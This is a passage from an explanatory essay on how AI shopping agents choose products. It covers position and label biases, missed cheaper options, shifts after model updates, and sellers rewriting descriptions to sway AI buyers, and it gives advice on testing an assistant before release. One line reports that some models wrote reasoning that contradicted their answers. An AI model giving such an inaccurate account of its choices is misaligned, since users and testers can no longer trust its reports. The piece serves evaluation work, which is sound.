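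| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The largest figures are the least certain. The researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market, so a doubled price may be outside the range they tested. Position still clearly has a large effect on two of the models.

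The best position also depends on the model. With eight identical products, each position should get 12.5% of the purchases, but the weights imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner 37% of the time and Claude would favour the second place in the top row, at 27%. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced purchases by all three models, lowering a 10% chance of purchase to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

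Some of the pages had a single correct choice. When one product was 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o missed it more than 25% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 63%. When one product was rated 0.1 higher, GPT-4o missed it 72% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29% and Gemini 2.0 Flash never. Choosing at random would miss the correct product 87.5% of the time.

GPT-4o scored perfectly on a similar rule when Buchanan and Foster asked it to choose between two investments, so it passed a dominance test in a short question but often failed one on a crowded page. The size of the differences probably explains part of this contrast, because failures in the shop became much rarer when the discount was 10%. Missing a 1% discount also costs the user very little.

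### Instructions, updates and sellers

Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce its effect. Telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained. It also remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, so page layout can't be the only cause.

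An update had a larger effect than these instructions. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row, and purchases shifted considerably between products. A company that had tested the preview would have wrongly predicted the choices of the version its customers used.

Switching to another company's model can also change what an assistant buys. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini bought it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands received no purchases. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens and colleagues ask what would happen if many agents were updated at the same time. A seller could lose many of its customers overnight without changing its product or price.

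Sellers can also adapt to the models. When another model rewrote one product's description, that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

These experiments still leave out much of what a shopping assistant does. The models could not open a product's page, and they did not have to search widely, remember an earlier purchase or pay. People also favour the top of a page, and without human shoppers for comparison, the results can't show whether the models are more biased than the customers they would replace.

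*EconEvals* (2025) covers more of the process by having agents use tools in simulated purchasing, scheduling and pricing tasks. It separates benchmarks, which measure how well an agent does a task, from litmus tests, which measure tendencies in its economic choices. A benchmark would test whether an agent finds the cheaper of two identical staplers, and a litmus test would measure how much more it pays for a higher rating. A company needs both kinds of result because an agent could always find the lowest price for a product and still value ratings far more than its user does.

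*EconEvals* uses artificial tasks, so it is easy to generate new and harder ones. This helps when models may have seen older tests in their training data. But the tasks are also simplified, and a litmus test can describe an agent's tendency without showing whether a particular user shares it.

### Testing an assistant before release

A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the whole assistant, with the system prompt, tools and memory that customers will get. It could connect the assistant to a copy of a real shop or booking site where payments have no effect. The tester should score what the assistant puts in the cart rather than the reasoning it writes, since some models have written reasoning that contradicted their answer. The tester should also run each task once with an empty memory and once with several months of notes, most of them irrelevant to the purchase.

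The tester should word each request in several ways, preferably using real customers' wording. Five wordings of each request, with the products in two orders, make ten versions. If the assistant buys different products across versions, the tester should work out how much the difference harms the user. Switching between a refundable and a nonrefundable flight may do harm, unlike switching between two nearly identical staplers.

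Dominance checks would reveal lapses. They could include a cheaper copy of the same product, a free refund from a confirmed payer and a worse room at a higher price. The tester should mix in scams that the assistant ought to refuse. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent checks is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so a company that wants to be 95% confident of a rate below 1% needs about 300 checks without a failure. Fifty clean checks would rule out only rates above about 6%. The checks should also vary, because 300 copies of one page could miss a problem that appears on every other page.

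The company should repeat these checks after every change to the model or the system prompt. Cook and colleagues suggest "preference audits" that track how a model's apparent goals shift over time, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes public profiles of each shopping agent's biases. A company could also run the quick one-word questions alongside the full test. If the results of both changed together over several updates, the one-word questions could give early warning of changes between full tests, though there is little evidence so far that they would.

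Whether the assistant serves its users is a separate matter, and only their own choices can settle it. Suppose 40 customers each choose from 30 saved pages of the real shop and, much as in Ellis and Huang's experiment, receive one of their choices at random. The assistant sees 20 of each customer's choices and predicts the other ten, which gives 400 predictions. If 80% are right, the standard error is about

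√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or two percentage points, and somewhat more because choices by the same person are related.

A score of 80% means little without something to compare it with. Always buying the most popular product might score 70%, and customers who see the same pages again a week later might repeat only 85% of their own choices. The assistant would then have achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement from 70% to 85%. For each wrong prediction, the tester could also ask how much money the customer would want in exchange for accepting the assistant's choice instead of her own. An assistant that is wrong 20% of the time may be worth using if a typical error costs 50 cents, but one that is wrong 5% of the time probably isn't if a typical error costs €200.
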